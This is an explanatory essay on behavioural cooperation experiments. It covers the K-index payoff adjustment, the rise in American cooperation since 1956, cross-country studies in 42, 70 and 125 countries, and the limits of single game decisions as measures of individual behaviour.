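Researchers who use the Databank adjust for payoffs with the K-index, the gain from mutual cooperation divided by the range of payoffs. The index was designed for two players, but *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*, the appendix to a meta-analysis of 2,340 cooperation rates, extends it to public goods games. The calculation uses the payoffs when everyone cooperates and when nobody does, along with the highest and lowest payoffs anyone can get. For a group of n people with a return of m, this gives

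K = (nm − 1) / (1 + (n − 2)m).

In both the transfer game and the public goods game, the K-index equals (B − 1)/(B + 1), where B is the benefit-to-cost ratio. A transfer game with k = 2 and a four-person public goods game with m = 0.4 both have a B of 2, so both have a K-index of 0.33. Adjusting for the K-index therefore treats them as equally favourable to cooperation.

The K-index also allows for some levelling off at high ratios. Raising B from 2 to 5 increases the index by 0.33, while raising it from 5 to 12 adds only 0.18. But two games with the same K-index can produce different behaviour, as Nosenzo and colleagues found when they tested pairs and groups of eight at a B of 3.

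The meta-analyses then estimate how cooperation changes with the K-index when other coded features stay the same. They use the logarithm of the odds of cooperating rather than percentages, which partly accounts for the fact that cooperation can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. On this scale, a change that raises cooperation from 40% to 51% would raise it from 90% to only 93%.

The size of the adjustment is uncertain. In the meta-analysis of 2,340 rates, an increase of 1 in the K-index raises the log-odds of cooperation by 0.89 when participants cannot communicate. Going from k = 2 to k = 10 would therefore raise cooperation from 40% to about 51%, an increase of about 11 points (margin of error roughly 8 to 13 points). *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* gives a coefficient of 0.44 for American experiments, which implies an increase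 of about 5 points (margin of error 1 to 9 points).

The adjustment may also need to differ between kinds of experiment. In the larger meta-analysis, the effect of the K-index falls by about four fifths when participants can talk to each other. Together, the coded features explain only about 13% of the variation in cooperation rates. They don't include whether participants saw their group members' behaviour after each round, because coders disagreed about this too often. This feedback matters in repeated games, where people lower their contributions after seeing others give less than they expected.

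### Sixty years of American experiments

Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022), in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, used the Databank to test the common belief that Americans have become less cooperative. They analysed 511 studies from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants, and found that cooperation rose from about 38% to 46%.

To adjust for payoffs, they included the K-index in their statistical model, along with features such as group size, repetition and communication. They removed 66 cooperation rates for which they couldn't use the index, and another 35 because the K-index or the return m was not between 0 and 1. They also removed seven extreme rates, between 93% and 97%, but including these made no difference to the conclusions.

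Payoffs are unlikely to explain the rise. The average K-index fell slightly over the years, so later participants had somewhat less reason to cooperate. The estimated yearly increase was almost the same with and without the adjustments.

The rise is small compared with the differences between experiments. The year of data collection alone explains about 2% of the variation, and the increase of 8 points is no larger than the uncertainty about how cooperation changes when k goes from 2 to 10. The timing is also unclear. In a model that allowed the trend to change direction, cooperation rose between 1968 and 1999, with no clear change afterwards. When the model had one more turning point, there was no clear change in any period.

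About 95% of the cooperation rates came from college students, so the result is mainly about students. It is evidence against a large decline in cooperation among them. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, found a similar trend in 254 studies from 1999 to 2019, with a larger increase over a shorter time.

In an announcement by VU Amsterdam, Spadaro offers a possible explanation for the American trend. People who are more independent of their families and close communities may need to trust and cooperate with strangers more often. The game results can't be used to test this explanation, since many other things changed in the United States over those 61 years.

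### Comparing countries

Three large projects have compared how much people in different countries cooperate with strangers. Romano, Sutter and colleagues ran the same online experiment in 42 nations (*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, 2021). Spadaro, Graf and colleagues combined existing studies (*Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, 2022). Andre, Boneva and colleagues added one cooperation decision to the Gallup World Poll, an international survey conducted by telephone or in person (*Global Evidence on Cooperation*, 2025).

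| | Romano and colleagues | Spadaro and colleagues | Andre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 42 countries | 70 societies | 125 countries |
| Evidence | 18,411 people | 1,506 studies | 50,339 people |
| Game | Transfer game with k = 2 | Many social dilemmas | Joint donation to a climate charity |
| Decisions per person | 12 | Varied | 1 |
| Cooperation rates | 34% to 49% | Very little variation between societies | 28% to 92% |

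Romano and colleagues gave each participant 10 units, worth about 25 minutes' pay at the average wage in the participant's country, and doubled whatever the participant sent to a partner. Participants made this decision 12 times, each time with a new partner, and learned nothing about their partners' choices. The partner was sometimes from the same country, sometimes from another, and sometimes of unknown nationality.

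The average person sent 41.5% of the endowment, and country averages ranged from 34% in Japan to 49% in Bolivia. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Most countries had about 390 participants, so each country's average would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way if individual giving varied as much as in the data Struwe and colleagues used to plan their sample. People sent about 3 points more to compatriots than to other partners, and this gap was similar across countries.

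Most of these decisions were hypothetical. In Brazil, India and Poland, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to play for real money, and found no clear difference in how much paid and unpaid participants sent. This makes it less likely that the lack of payment distorted the comparison, though it doesn't rule out an effect in other countries.

Spadaro and colleagues, by contrast, found very little variation in cooperation between societies after controlling for ten features of the studies. Grouping societies by culture explained none of this variation, and neither did the quality of institutions, religion, trust or any of the other national characteristics they tested. They found the same pattern in a separate analysis of 514 studies from 41 American states.

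Andre and colleagues found by far the largest differences. Worldwide, 69% of people cooperated, but the rate ranged from 28% in Egypt to 91% or 92% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. The spread was four times what sampling error alone would produce. Countries with higher cooperation tended to be richer, with a correlation of 0.62 between the cooperation rate and the logarithm of GDP per person.

### The game in the 125-country study

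The American participants in Andre and colleagues' study could take either $100 or $70 for themselves. If both members of a pair took $70, the researchers would donate $400 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Taking $70 counts as cooperating.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $70, $70, and $400 to the charity | $70, $100 |
| **You defect** | $100, $70 | $100, $100 |

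Counting only the players' own money, T and P are both $100, and R and S are both $70. This is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because R would have to be larger than P, and here each player takes home $30 more if both defect than if both cooperate.

Valuing the donation doesn't turn the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma either. If a player values each donated dollar at v dollars of their own, mutual cooperation is worth 70 + 400v to them, which is more than the $100 from mutual defection when v is above 0.075. But defecting on a cooperator also pays $100, so a player with a v above 0.075 does better by cooperating when the other player cooperates. A Prisoner's Dilemma requires R to be above P and below T, which is impossible here because T equals P.

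For two people who value the donation this much, the game is a coordination problem, because each wants to cooperate if the other does and to keep the extra $30 otherwise. The conflict is mainly between the two players and everyone else who would benefit from less global warming. Together, the players can give up $60 to produce a $400 donation that mostly benefits other people. Andre and colleagues chose this arrangement to measure willingness to pay for a common good that helps distant strangers.

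Expectations therefore matter differently in the donation game than in the transfer game. In the transfer game, the partner receives the gift whatever they choose, so an altruist can decide without guessing what the partner will do. In the donation game, cooperating achieves nothing if the other person defects, so a player will cooperate only if they think the chance that the other will cooperate is at least 0.075/v. For someone with v = 0.12, this threshold is 62.5%, so they would cooperate in a country where they expected three quarters of people to cooperate and defect in one where they expected half to.

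### Why the country results differ

The need to rely on a partner could make differences between countries larger. If people in one country are a little more generous and expect a little more from each other, both differences will raise cooperation in the donation game. Andre and colleagues found that countries with average expectations one standard deviation higher cooperated 0.57 standard deviations more, on average. Participants stated these expectations after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit their choice.

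Attitudes to climate change may add to the differences. Even a person who is generous towards strangers has little reason to cooperate if they doubt that the charity will do any good. Cooperation was higher in countries with stronger social norms favouring climate action. This could reflect a general willingness to cooperate or a specific concern about global warming.

Cooperating also cost poorer people more relative to their income. Andre and colleagues adjusted the dollar amounts to buy about the same in every country, but the same goods are worth more to someone with less money. In purchasing power, $30 is 1% of an annual income of $3,000 and 0.05% of an income of $60,000. Romano and colleagues avoided this problem by tying the amounts to wages. The difference in relative cost may explain some of the link between cooperation and GDP. Within countries, too, cooperators had incomes about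 25% higher than defectors.

This explanation depends on people taking the amounts seriously, though the chance of payment was small. In the 114 countries with real incentives, the researchers drew one country at random and paid a tenth of its participants. Each person's decision therefore had about a 1 in 1,140 chance of counting, so cooperating cost them less than 3 cents on average. In the other 11 countries the decision was hypothetical.

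The form of the choice also matters. Romano and colleagues let people send any amount and averaged over 12 decisions, while Andre and colleagues offered one choice between two options. This may be one reason why Andre and colleagues found a wider range of rates.

Spadaro and colleagues had to compare studies that used different protocols in different places. If one country's researchers prefer small groups and high returns, while another's prefer repeated games with low returns, the analysis has to separate the effect of the country from the effect of the game. If the adjustments are imperfect, much of the remaining variation comes from the experiments, and real differences between countries are hard to see. Andre and colleagues give this as a likely reason for the disagreement.

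They also point out that 85% of the studies used students and 80% used Western samples. Students in different countries may resemble each other more than the general populations do. But this can't fully explain the lack of correlation, because Andre and colleagues recalculated their own cooperation rates using only educated people under 35 and still found no correlation with the results of Spadaro and colleagues.

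Even the two projects that each used one protocol in every country agree only weakly. Across the 42 countries they share, the rates measured by Andre and colleagues account for about 9% of the variation in those of Romano and colleagues. Egypt and Taiwan are more than 60 points apart in the donation game, but in the transfer game Egyptians sent 41% and Taiwanese participants sent 43%. Calling Egyptians uncooperative on the basis of one game would therefore be unwise, especially as they gave about as much as the average participant in the other.

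### Whether the same people cooperate elsewhere

If a game measures a general tendency to cooperate, people who cooperate in it should also cooperate in other games. In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand called this tendency the "cooperative phenotype". *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* tested the idea with more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that their cooperation was stable across settings and over time. The result doesn't show whether the tendency comes from genes or upbringing.

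The tendency may extend beyond social dilemmas. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* reports an experiment in which the same people faced ten situations, which tested qualities such as generosity, trust, fairness and willingness to divide labour, as well as free riding. People's behaviour was fairly consistent, and many of these qualities were correlated.

People's behavior looks less consistent across games when researchers try to sort them into types. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, had the same people play a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game in which some players respond to what others have done. People who cooperated conditionally in the Prisoner's Dilemma also matched others' contributions more closely in the public goods game. But behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not predict well who would be selfish in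 the public goods game. A person who defects on one partner may still give something when they can choose any amount.

Agreement between games is also only partial evidence that they measure cooperation in general. Someone who misunderstands one game may misunderstand a similar one, and someone who wants to appear generous to the researchers may act generously in both. A stronger test is whether the games predict behaviour outside them. Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez reported in 2019 that people's choices in several such games poorly predicted whether they helped others or gave to charity in the field.

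Roggenkamp (2025), in *A comment on 'growth and inequality in public good provision'*, found no correlation between play in a public goods game and climate action among students or in the general population. The game was dynamic, meaning that a group's earnings in one round determined how much its members could contribute in the next. Contributions in such a game depend heavily on how the group has done so far, so the result is weak evidence about single-decision games. An earlier version of the paper, *Revisiting ‘Growth and Inequality in Public Good Provision’* (Roggenkamp, 2024), reports that the comparison was with a charitable dictator game, in which people choose how much money to give to charity. The "climate action" therefore seems to have been a donation within the experiment, not something people did in daily life.

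A donation also differs from a contribution to a shared pool. A conditional cooperator gives to the pool because they expect others to give, but a donor in a dictator game has no partner to match. Someone can be a reliable team member and have little interest in charity. The lack of correlation is a problem for predicting climate donations from game scores, but the games may still measure cooperation among people who depend on each other.

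### Links between countries

Andre and colleagues found closer links when they compared whole countries. A cooperation rate one standard deviation higher, or about 12 percentage points, was associated with 9.9 more blood donations per 1,000 inhabitants and with a share of people fully vaccinated against COVID-19 that was 9.4 percentage points higher. Cooperation rates accounted for 37% of the variation in blood donation across 113 countries and 16% of the variation in full vaccination across 123.

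These comparisons don't adjust for income. Rich countries have more clinics for blood donation and a larger supply of vaccines. They also had higher cooperation rates, so the links could exist even if cooperative individuals were no more likely than others to donate blood. Andre and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour may also depend on institutions, including the rules on blood donation.

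The evidence from the pandemic is mixed too. Andre and colleagues describe a separate analysis by Romano and others, who found no consistent link between a country's level of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and either helpful behaviour during the pandemic or support for restrictions. The two analyses used different games and outcomes, so it isn't clear whether the donation game is a better measure or happens to be more closely related to national wealth.

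### Interpreting a score

Links between games and individual behaviour are weak partly because a single decision is an unreliable measure of a person. Many people in the experiments by Gächter and colleagues cooperated in some games and defected in others, so any one of their choices would have been misleading.

This kind of noise hides real relationships. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences between people. Suppose the true correlation between people's willingness to cooperate in a game and in daily life is 0.5, and a single observation of each has a reliability of 0.4. A researcher can then expect to find a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.4), or 0.2. A study with 100 people would fail to detect a correlation of that size about half the time.

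Averaging several decisions from each person gives a more reliable measure. If four decisions were equally reliable and their errors were unrelated, their average would have a reliability of 0.73, and the expected correlation would rise to 0.27. In *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020) averaged each person's choices over several trials with different payoffs, in three kinds of social dilemma, and compared the result with a wide range of self-reported behaviour, such as donations and commuting. They noted that most earlier research had used only one version of a game or one kind of behaviour. Varying the payoffs also reduces floor and ceiling effects, since a person who always cooperates at a high multiplier may not do so at a low one.

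A measure that is unreliable for individuals can still work well for groups, because individual errors tend to cancel out in an average. This is why Capraro could estimate a gender gap of a few points from decisions that are poor measures of any one person. Games are most useful for comparisons in which everyone faces the same payoffs and the researcher changes one thing. *How well do economic games model collective climate action? (2026)*, a review of 165 sources, describes them as tools for measuring cooperation while controlling other influences.

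Suppose 60% of people in a transfer game with a multiplier of k = 3 give up their $0.10 endowment so that an anonymous stranger receives $0.30. If 75% of another randomly chosen group cooperate in the same game after a short discussion, the discussion probably increased cooperation. But if the second group is from another country and played at k = 5, the researcher can't tell how much of the difference is due to the country. Testing both groups at k = 2, 3 and 5 would show whether one cooperates more at every multiplier or, like towns B and C, only at some.
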